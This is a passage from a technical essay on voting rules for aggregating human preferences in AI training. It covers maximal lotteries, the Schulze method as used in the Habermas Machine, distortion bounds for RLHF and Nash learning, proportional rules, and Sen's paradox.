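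The required preferences do not depend on how much better one response is than another. Suppose an annotator thinks A is excellent, B is almost as good and C is dangerous. They would have to prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, because A is better than B and comes up more than half the time. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people chose between lotteries in this way, but choosing this way is hard to defend when one of the responses could cause serious harm.

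Standard expected-utility theory instead assumes that annotators weigh outcomes by strength of preference. Brandl and Brandt show that, under this assumption, the conditions can hold only when each annotator divides the responses into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which ranks responses by how many annotators accept them.

The rule also satisfies reinforcement, which means that if it selects the same lottery for two separate groups, it also selects that lottery for the combined group. Condorcet-consistent rules can't have this property unless they use chance.

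### How far independence of irrelevant alternatives holds

For lotteries, IIA requires that if two groups of annotators have the same preferences over all lotteries on a set of responses, the two groups' collective preferences over those lotteries must also be the same. The comparison between A and B therefore depends only on how annotators rank A against B. In the nine-annotator example, A beats B by one vote no matter where C appears in the rankings.

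But this does not mean that A's probability stays ahead of B's. When all three responses are available, B is more likely than A (5/9 against 1/3), and when C is removed, A becomes certain. The other responses can have equally large effects:

| Responses available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| A, B | 100% | 0% | not included |
| A, C | 0% | not included | 100% |
| B, C | not included | 100% | 0% |

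C has a probability of 11%, less than A's, but removing B raises it to 100%. If we rank responses by their probabilities, the rule violates the menu version of IIA, because removing B reverses the order of A and C. It also violates Luce's version, because the ratio of A's probability to C's changes.

Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker property, which Brandl and Brandt call contraction consistency. A chosen lottery remains a valid choice when responses to which it gives zero probability are removed. In one of their examples, 100 delegates choose between four budget proposals, and the maximal lottery gives A and B one sixth each, C two thirds and D zero. If D is withdrawn, the other probabilities stay the same. Under Borda scoring, removing a losing response can change which response wins.

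The Gemma experiment on IIA tested only this safe case. Blue was a Condorcet winner, so green had zero probability and SPO chose blue with or without it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that maximal lottery methods satisfy IIA, but in the cyclic colour example, removing any one of the three colours would have made one remaining colour certain and reduced the other's probability to zero.

### Pareto efficiency for lotteries

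Brandl and Brandt define Pareto efficiency for lotteries as well as single responses. If no annotator prefers lottery q to lottery p and at least one prefers p to q, then p must be collectively preferred to q.

A maximal lottery gives zero probability to any response that everyone likes less than some available alternative. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but a maximal lottery includes b. Every response in a maximal lottery breaks even against the lottery, so b does too. But a does at least as well as b against every other response, and does better against b than b does against itself. So a would beat the lottery on average, which no response can do.

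The guarantee uses the same assumption about preferences over lotteries. Consider three annotators who all rank a cautious answer, M, third.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, M, C |
| 2 | B, C, M, A |
| 3 | C, A, M, B |

M loses to each of the other responses by two to one, so the maximal lottery gives M probability zero and each of the others probability one third. If each annotator values their four responses at 1, 0.9, 0.89 and 0, from best to worst, the lottery is worth 0.63 on average to each of them, while M is worth 0.89. All three would therefore prefer to have M for certain. The maximal lottery never chooses M because it depends on how many annotators prefer one response to another, not how strongly they prefer it. Borda and Copeland wouldn't choose M either, since rankings don't show how much worse the last response is than the third.

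### Exact and approximate clones

Maximal lotteries are independent of clones in Tideman's sense. If the developer replaces C in the nine-annotator example with two versions that every annotator ranks next to each other, A keeps its probability of 1/3 and B keeps its 5/9. The two versions share the remaining 1/9, or the more popular one gets all of it. In the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", if 60% of annotators prefer cats, both cat answers beat "dog", so "dog" gets zero probability even though neither cat answer has a majority of first places.

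Paraphrases are harder because a few annotators may rank another response between them. Suppose 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer a to b, so a is chosen with probability one. The developer then adds a slightly better wording of b. Everyone prefers it to the original, and three of a's supporters also prefer it to a, so it beats a by 502 to 498 and takes all the probability. When two answers are almost equally popular, the one the developer samples in more wordings therefore has more chances to beat the other. A defender could reply that most annotators do prefer the new wording to a.

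A maximal lottery stays maximal when a worse copy of a response is added. If the copy never does better than the original against any response, it cannot beat a lottery that the original could not beat. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves this for a version of the rule that allows for uncertainty about the preferences. It applies the rule to ranking AI models, where developers can crowd a leaderboard with minor variants and old checkpoints.

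### Objections to answering at random

The most obvious objection is inconsistency. With the probabilities from the nine-annotator example, two people who ask the same question get different answers 57% of the time. This may not matter for a question about favourite colours, but people asking about their legal rights could reasonably expect the same answer. A developer could draw one response and reuse it for everyone, but would then have to recognise when two prompts ask the same question. People who dislike that response would also lose the chance of getting a different one.

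Supporters can reply that a fixed answer would be harder to justify. If the model always answered B, five of the nine annotators would prefer A, so the developer could not defend B by appealing to a majority. The lottery beats or ties with every alternative. That argument works only if the model actually samples its answers. Developers sometimes set a model to choose the most likely word at each step, as Tsai and colleagues in effect did when they evaluated theirs. For single-word answers like the colours, the model would then always answer B.

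A more serious problem arises when one answer is dangerous. Suppose A is a refusal, B is general safety advice and C is detailed instructions for something harmful. Each answer has an 11% chance of being C, so a user who asks ten times has a 69% chance of seeing C at least once. For such prompts, the developer needs a fixed policy. Limiting the choice to refusing or complying would avoid randomness unless the annotators split evenly, but it would remove B, the compromise.

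The method also requires more computation. A reward model can score 32 responses to a prompt with 32 predictions, while comparing every pair takes 496. Training can compare each response with fewer opponents, but this makes the rewards noisier. Errors also matter more when majorities are narrow. If one of the three annotators who rank the responses C-A-B switched A and B, B would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would rise from 56% to 100%. A preference model that is slightly wrong about a close vote could cause the same change.

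Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often a prompt has no Condorcet winner. Among the designs that Zhu and colleagues' panels ranked, at most 15% of prompts could have lacked one on any single criterion. For the other prompts, a maximal lottery would choose a single design, and so would the Copeland rule if the developer had reliable majority labels. Condorcet winners may be rarer with longer lists of responses, and the lottery would then choose at random more often.

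## The Habermas Machine: a majority-consistent rule applied to real groups

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people who disagree find a statement they can all accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Standard RLHF combines people's preferences implicitly, but this system holds an explicit election among possible statements and counts the votes with the Schulze method, which is majority-consistent. Nasipuri and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine to test linear rewards.

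### From opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They write in private and never talk to each other. The system then takes three steps:

1. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
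2. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, given that person's opinion.
3. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft.

The system repeats these steps to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner again, this time from their actual rankings. Each participant then writes a critique of the winning statement. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the group ranks those too. Finally, participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

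The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model, but it scores each statement separately for each participant, so the voting rule handles disagreements within the group.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with independence of clones so that very similar drafts would not split the vote, which is a risk when one model writes all 16 drafts. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine*, which draws on the article's supplementary materials, gives robustness to strategic voting as a second reason for choosing the rule.

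### The Schulze method step by step

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) illustrates the method with an example of 21 voters and four alternatives, which we can treat as participants and statements.

| Participants | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | D, C, B, A |

Every statement loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner.

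| Majority preference | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| D over B | 19 to 2 | 17 |
| C over B | 15 to 6 | 9 |
| A over C | 14 to 7 | 7 |
| B over A | 13 to 8 | 5 |
| C over D | 12 to 9 | 3 |
| D over A | 11 to 10 | 1 |

The method uses chains of majority wins, called paths. For instance, D beats B and B beats A, so there is a path from D to A through B. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. To compare two statements, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and ranks the statement with the stronger path higher.

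For example, D beats A directly by a margin of only 1, but the path from D to A through B has margins of 17 and 5, so its strength is 5. The only path from A to D goes through C, with margins of 7 and 3, so its strength is 3. D therefore ranks above A. The table shows the strongest path for every pair.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
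| C | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
| D | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

D wins because its path to each rival is stronger than the rival's path back. The full ranking is D, A, C, B. C beats D head to head, but the method overrides this narrow majority because D has a stronger path to C, through B and A. Schulze proves that comparisons of path strength never form a cycle.

But they can produce ties, especially in small groups. If three statements form a majority cycle among five people, at least two of the three majorities must be 3 to 2, and the method leaves at least two statements tied. Schulze breaks such ties by drawing ballots at random. In an example with five voters, two of the three alternatives each win half the time.

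### What the rule guarantees

A Condorcet winner always comes first because it has a direct path to every rival, and no path leads back to it since no statement beats it. The method is therefore also majority-consistent. It is Pareto efficient too. If everyone prefers a to b, the path from a to b has the greatest possible strength. An equally strong path from b to a would need a chain of unanimous preferences, which is impossible because everyone would then also prefer b to a.

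The method violates the menu version of IIA. If B is removed from the example, D's only path to A is its direct win by one vote, while A still has a path of strength 3 to D. A now wins and D falls from first place to last, although 19 of the 21 participants preferred D to B. The method also violates Arrow's version. If the four participants who rank the statements D-B-A-C swap A and B, A wins, even though nobody has changed their order of A and D. The method satisfies a weaker condition, that removing a statement outside the Smith set never changes the winner.

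Whoever supplies the drafts can therefore affect the result without changing anyone's opinion. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of influence, in which an organiser adds or deletes candidates to change who wins. Schulze is one of the rules it covers. In the Habermas Machine, the drafting model has this power, and it can affect the result even if nobody intends it to.

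Independence of clones limits the problem. If the model wrote five versions of B and every participant ranked them next to each other, D would still win. But, as with maximal lotteries, a paraphrase can change the winner if some participants rank another statement between it and the original. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that the Schulze method lacks a stronger property, meant to make the protection against clones easy for voters to recognise.

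Robustness to strategic voting has limits too. In the example, the eight participants who rank A first can make A win by moving D from third place to last. Participants don't cast ballots in the simulated election, so they would have to write misleading opinions to change their predicted rankings.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

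This is a modest advantage over amateurs. The mediators were not professionals, but they were trained for the task, so the LessWrong explainer is not quite right to call them untrained. They could also earn a large bonus. Each mediator wrote a single statement, whereas the machine could choose among 16 drafts. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

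The main experiments had no human mediator and covered 1,047 discussions. The researchers measured group agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100.

| Participants | Preferred the revised statement to the initial one | Change in group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First main cohort | 68% | +8.6 points |
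| Second main cohort | 64% | +9.3 points |
| Third main cohort | 66% | +5.9 points |
| People who only read each other's opinions | not applicable | −0.5 points |

In a group of five, one person who switches from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an average gain of eight points equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

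Tessler and colleagues tested whether people preferred the revised statements only because they had put more work into them. They had another 245 people write critiques, then rank some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. The participants preferred the statements that used the critiques.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They converted the opinions and statements into points in an embedding and measured where each lay between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is a rough measure, since an opinion's position in the embedding explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

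The Schulze method does not give minorities this extra weight. If three of five people rank a one-sided statement first, it wins. Minorities gain influence earlier, when the model uses their critiques to write drafts that some of the majority also like. In one session on compulsory voting, the system proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, a compromise no participant had suggested.

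Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in a virtual citizens' assembly that held three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again, which supports the earlier result, though both come from the same researchers and system.

### How much the voting rule explains

In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed, based on experiments that removed parts of the system. But the simulated election combines the reward model's predictions with the Schulze method, so this finding does not show how much the voting rule alone contributed.

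None of the seven evaluation experiments listed in the 2024 article compares Schulze with another rule. An earlier version of the system used welfare functions, which combine predicted strengths of approval instead of rankings. Some weighted everyone equally, and one depended only on the most dissatisfied participant. Tessler and colleagues now favour rankings because welfare functions require strengths of preference to be comparable between people, and may reward participants who exaggerate.

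The choice of the Schulze method probably matters little. Copeland and maximal lotteries select the same statement as Schulze's method whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Even without one, similar rules often agree. Schulze cites simulations in which his method matched minimax, a rule that picks the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, in almost 99% of cases. Borda could differ more, since it can pass over a majority winner. The participants' rankings are public, so researchers could recount them under several rules and see how often the winner changes.

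The quality of the predictions may matter more. A draft that three of five people would rank first can lose the simulated election if the reward model mispredicts how one of those three would rank it. The participants cannot correct this in their later vote, because they never see the rejected drafts, and the vote's guarantees cover only the statements on the ballot.

Training on people's rankings helped with prediction. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the researchers prompted but did not train for the task, predicted the rankings less accurately than the small reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. The LessWrong explainer also describes a session on compulsory voting in which a statement from the full system won the first round, but one produced without a simulated election won the second. The revised statements were all very similar,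 so it mattered little which one the election selected.

### Voters who are present

When a developer trains a general model, a sample of annotators influences the answers other people will get to prompts nobody has written yet. The Habermas Machine's reward model also has to handle new questions and new people, but its predictions only determine which statements the group sees. The group members themselves then vote on those statements and criticise the winner.

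The axioms are much easier to apply to the Habermas Machine because each ballot has a short list of statements and a complete ranking from each voter, so anyone can check whether the majority's favourite won. Different groups can also receive different statements, while a general model has to serve people who disagree with the annotators and had no vote.

### Criticism and larger groups

Most critics object to the system's purpose rather than its voting rule. *Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2024 assessment, describes the process as a very controlled form of deliberation because participants cannot interact directly. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not hold that deliberation should be structured to reach consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo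 Hernández examines the norms and values built into the design.

Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They note that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. That is reasonable, but they still trained the system to produce statements that people endorse, and a vague statement could win every vote and satisfy every axiom without settling anything. The 2026 follow-up acknowledges that larger groups might get short, bland statements.

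The follow-up also proposes a way to include 1,000 people. They would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. This would make the process easier to inspect, but it could violate majority consistency. If every stage followed its own majority, a position could win with the support of 216 of the 1,000 people, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

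*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit on scale. People still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, however many opinions an AI mediator can process. Habermolt has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Schulze lists it among the systems that use the method. But if the representatives also cast the votes, a majority winner is only the statement that most representatives rank first. Whether most of the people they represent would rank it first depends again on how well a model predicts those people's preferences.

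## A population split sixty to forty: strong preferences and minorities

Majority consistency does not depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose a user asks for a joke to tell at a retirement party. Response A has a crude punchline and response B a clean one. Most people find A slightly funnier, but the rest find it offensive. The table shows what each response is worth to each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

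| People | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

A is the majority winner, but B has almost twice the average value. Borda, Copeland, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries all choose A too. Borda favours compromises, but with only two responses there is no compromise to choose. By May's theorem, any rule that chose B would break at least one of the theorem's conditions.

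The case against A is stronger if the situation recurs with different people in the minority. Suppose five annotators judge five such prompts. On each prompt, three of them have the majority's values and two have the minority's, and every annotator is in the minority twice. If A wins every time, each annotator gets a total value of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If B wins every time, each gets 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. Following the majority on each prompt respects every unanimous preference between two responses, but it produces a model that all five annotators like less than one that always gives B.

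Similar reasoning supports maximising average value in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises that goal but describes the usual argument for it, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose everyone, including the AI system, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and has the same beliefs, and the system prefers one prospect to another whenever all the people do. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He defended equal weights by imagining someone who does not know which person they will be. Such a person would expect 0.36 from A and 0.70 from B.

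Choosing by average value gives up majority consistency but keeps Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. If everyone values a above b, a has the higher average. Neither average depends on a third response. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the method uses numbers as well as rankings.

However, the numbers must be comparable between people. Suppose a developer doubts that they are and rescales each person's values to run from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite. A then averages 0.6 and B 0.4. If the developer adds a blank response that everyone values at 0, A still averages 0.6, but B rises to 0.9 because the majority's preference for A over B is small on the new scale. The rescaled rule violates IIA because adding the blank response reverses the ranking of A and B.

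### What comparisons reveal about strength

A vote records which response a person prefers, but not by how much. The same 60–40 vote would occur if the majority valued A at 1 and B at 0 while the minority valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A would average 0.80 and B 0.24. A rule that uses only the votes gives the same result for both populations, so it fails to maximise average value in at least one of them.

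People's choices are not perfectly consistent, though, and the inconsistency carries some information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a response's score is its value to that person multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper writes β for this number, which is unrelated to the β that sets how strongly RLHF optimises.)

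If people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. In the joke example, the majority would choose A just 61% of the time, because they hardly care, while the minority would choose B 99% of the time. B would win 63% of all comparisons. A wins only if s is above 16.1, a value at which people would choose the response worth 0 about once in ten million comparisons.

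The option that wins most of the recorded choices can therefore differ from the one most people value more. When s is 4.6, both RLHF and Nash learning would select B, even though 60% of the population values A more.

### Distortion

For a given population, a method's ratio is the highest average value that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value of the model that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. In the joke example, a method that returned A would have a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. A method's *distortion* is its largest ratio over all populations.

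If people always chose what they valued more, the distortion of majority rule would have no limit. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but B's average value is 96 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward 0.

With inconsistent choices, the worst case is finite. The paper proves that Nash learning has a distortion of

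D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

It also proves that no method can guarantee a better ratio for every number of responses if each person provides only one comparison. RLHF with no limit on how far the model may move has a distortion of at most D(s)². As s grows, this distortion is at least roughly s, about twice the figure for Nash learning.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
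|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Nash learning is based on majorities, but it has the best guarantee for average value because of the shape of the choice curve. The curve is steepest when two responses are almost equally good and flattens as the gap widens. A weak preference therefore produces more votes per unit of value than a strong one, but at most D(s) times as many. Nash learning produces a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average value. Its average value can therefore be lower than that alternative's by at most a factor of D(s).

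RLHF has no such direct protection, because its winner can lose head to head to the response with the highest average value. The proof has to connect these two responses through their results against other responses, and the factor D(s) enters twice.

The example showing that D(s) is unavoidable resembles the joke example, but with a smaller minority. Let s be 4.6, and suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The recorded choices then split evenly between any two responses. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin flips, and no method can identify the special response, although its average value is 2.34 times that of any other. If each person made several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within each person's answers, so the lower bound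 would no longer apply to every possible method, though it would still apply to RLHF and Nash learning.

When the trained model must stay close to the starting model, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the paper's example, one response, c, is so common in the comparison data that the rewards for two others, a and b, depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. A tiny minority's strong preference for b gives it slightly more wins against c than a has, even though a's average value is far higher. If the starting model almost never produces c, the trained model is in effect limited to a and b, and RLHF trains it to produce b.

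This failure occurs only when the comparison data look very different from the starting model's output. The paper does not establish how badly RLHF can do when the data match that output. If the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed s.

These results are a good argument for Nash learning over RLHF, but a weaker one for majority consistency. The guarantee depends on people choosing inconsistently when they don't care much about the outcome. The more reliably people choose what they value, the closer the recorded majority is to the real one, and the larger D(s) becomes.

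### Asking people how much they care

Inconsistency may also be a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

They prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the best model, because comparisons do not show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Their theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so the difficulty arises even without disagreement between people.

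Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, each of which took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This result shows that the answers were more than noise, though we would expect some advantage because only the first model had seen amounts.

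If payments matched the values in the joke example, the majority would offer 0.1 each for A and the minority 1 each for B. B would win by 0.40 to 0.06, averaged over the population. But Whitfill and Slocum collected no money, so exaggeration cost nothing. If everyone claimed the maximum, A would win by 0.60 to 0.40, as in a majority vote. Amounts also reflect wealth. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which corrects for wealth but also hides whether some people care more than others across all prompts.

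### Giving each group a share

Another objection to choosing A is that 40% of people get nothing they want, and this holds even without measuring how strong their preferences are. A model could instead answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, as if it picked a person at random and returned that person's favourite. Social choice theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*.

A method that sees only pairwise comparisons cannot carry out this rule exactly, because the comparisons do not show which response each person ranks first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation. The approximation scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to the rival it does worst against. The share who rank the response first cannot be larger than this score. Each response's probability is then proportional to its score.

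In the joke example, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. In the earlier example with nine annotators, the worst results are 2 of 9 for A, 4 of 9 for B and 3 of 9 for C. These match the number of annotators who ranked each response first, and the probabilities are 22%, 44% and 33%. Under the maximal lottery, they were 33%, 56% and 11%.

The match is not always exact. The first section described two groups of three annotators with identical pairwise results. Two annotators ranked A first in one group, and only one did in the other. The rule of Kim and colleagues gives A 50% and the other two responses 25% each in both cases. Each response's percentage is still at least three quarters of the percentage of people who rank it first.

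Xiao and colleagues reach the same 60–40 answer through a property they call *group preference matching*. They divide the annotators into groups whose preferences a Bradley-Terry model can fit, find the response probabilities that match each group's preferences, and average them in proportion to group size. They state that the choice of groups does not affect the result, but it can if the model has to fit only the pairwise votes. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A-B-C and another ranks them C-B-A. As one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a probability of one third. As two groups, they give A and C one half each and B zero. In practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest using each response's share of first places, which is random dictatorship again.

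They prove that standard reward training can violate this property. With two responses, the reward model recovers the right ratio, but the language model may not preserve it. If both responses start out equally likely, the trained model answers A 60% of the time when RLHF's β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 10.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a collection of reward models to preserve the disagreement among annotators. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the joke example, one reward model that scores A higher gets a weight of 0.6, and one that scores B higher gets 0.4. A developer can train a language model on each reward model, then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let each user choose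 a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

| Method | Result in the joke example | Majority winner gets all the probability | Pareto efficiency | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Kim and colleagues | A 60%, B 40% | No | Yes | No |
| Group preference matching, using first places | A 60%, B 40% | No | Yes | No |
| Pairwise calibration, exact | Reward models that prefer A have 60% of the weight | No | Yes | Only for the share on each pair |

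All three methods respect unanimity. When everyone prefers one response to another, the less preferred one gets no probability, or ranks lower in every reward model. Kim and colleagues prove that no proportional rule can also be Condorcet-consistent in the sense of giving the Condorcet winner a probability of one. Their own rule always gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability, because more than half of the people prefer that response to each rival.

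IIA cannot fail with just two responses, but the first two methods violate it in the example with nine annotators. B is twice as likely as A when all three responses are available. If the developer removes C, the three annotators who ranked it first support A instead, and A's probability rises to 56%, against 44% for B.

In a calibrated collection, the share for each pair depends only on how annotators order that pair, so the problem arises only when someone samples a single answer. For the two groups of three annotators with identical comparisons, a perfectly calibrated collection might produce A two thirds of the time or one third. The paper acknowledges that pairwise data cannot settle such questions.

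There is some evidence that these methods can work. Kim and colleagues applied theirs to 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won about 77–78% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, but gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. The proportional rule won only 60%, but gave every film that someone ranked first at least 49% of its proportional share. Proportionality was much harder to achieve when they fine-tuned a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours. The worst-served group's favourite got only 9% of its share.

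For pairwise calibration, the researchers trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets. Two to four models often matched the share of annotators preferring each response more closely than any single model that always picks a side. On the joke example, a single model that always prefers A has a squared error of 0.16, while two models can reach zero. Disagreement of this size also occurs in real data such as MultiPref, where the larger side averages only 63% of annotators.

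Proportional methods also ignore strength of preference, since a group gets the same share whether it cares a lot or hardly at all. They reserve a share even for people with extreme views. If 5% of annotators want the model to insult users, a strictly proportional model would insult 5% of users. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree most with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. It also recommends a neutral answer or a refusal on many contested questions instead of a faithful sample of opinion.

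### When preferences are the wrong target

All of these proposals assume that a model should follow some combination of people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions this. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, which is different from saying what they want for themselves or what would be best overall. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, that does not settle whether the model should reproduce them.

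The paper's sharpest criticism is of giving annotators' judgements of harm equal weight. If most annotators fail to notice a kind of discrimination, this will train the model to ignore it too. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, or even letting the person with the strongest objection decide. It would let copyright holders veto copying, regardless of what the majority prefers. More generally, it proposes training a model to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on.

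In the joke example, one such standard might be that a good assistant does not offend the guests. This standard would select B without a vote on the two jokes. But people may also disagree about the standard, and then someone has to settle that disagreement.

Still, a vote on a standard can turn out differently from votes on individual responses. In the version with five prompts, all five annotators would support a rule against offensive jokes, because each of them is sometimes offended. If the same two annotators were offended every time, the other three would get 3.0 in total without the rule and 2.5 with it, and they could vote it down. Voting on a standard therefore protects people who take turns being in the minority, but not a permanent minority.

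### Sen's paradox

Even Pareto efficiency, the least controversial of the three properties, can conflict with individual rights. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 and illustrated it with an example about two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it |

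Prude would rather endure reading the book than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd thinks Prude would benefit from it. Suppose each has the right to decide whether to read the book. Prude's right rules out the outcome where Prude reads it, since Prude prefers that nobody does. Lewd's right rules out the outcome where nobody reads it, since Lewd would rather read it. The only outcome left is that Lewd reads it, but Pareto efficiency rules this out because both would prefer Prude to read it.

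*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. Under this theorem, no rule that accepts every preference profile can satisfy Pareto efficiency and also let at least two people each decide one private matter. Sen's proof uses neither transitivity nor IIA, so weakening either does not remove the impossibility. Mishra's example, about whether a model should call a political party fascist, contains no conflict as printed, because "not fascist" satisfies all the requirements. The conflict appears if the second person ranks "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "it's complicated" last.

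Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that developers should build models for particular groups or tasks. This goes further than the theorem, because a conflict arises only for some combinations of preferences, typically when people care about one another's private choices. A developer could decide not to count such preferences. In Sen's story, that means letting Lewd read the book although both people would prefer another outcome, so protecting rights gives up some Pareto efficiency.

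### Replies in defence of the majority

A supporter of majority rule can accept rights as limits that apply before anyone votes. The developer first removes the responses that violate a right, and the majority then chooses among the rest. The rule remains majority-consistent among those responses. If A insults a guest's religion and people have a right not to face such insults, B wins because it is the only response left.

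This reply deals with serious harms better than with strong preferences in general. If the 40% simply hate puns, they have lost just as much value, but few people would say that A violated their rights. The reply also doesn't justify every unanimous preference, since all the annotators might like a story that infringes the copyright of someone who had no vote.

Another reply is that many questions do not need a shared answer. If the model can tell who dislikes crude jokes, it can give each person the response they prefer.

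| Policy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B for everyone | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Each person's favourite | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

Personalisation does better than any single answer, and it lets the majority keep its choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to personalise when people belong to several overlapping groups. The method trains one model that takes a user's groups into account. With enough comparisons, no fixed way of answering beats the model by more than a small margin in any group's votes. Each group then gets the same distortion guarantee, D(s), that Nash learning gives the whole population.

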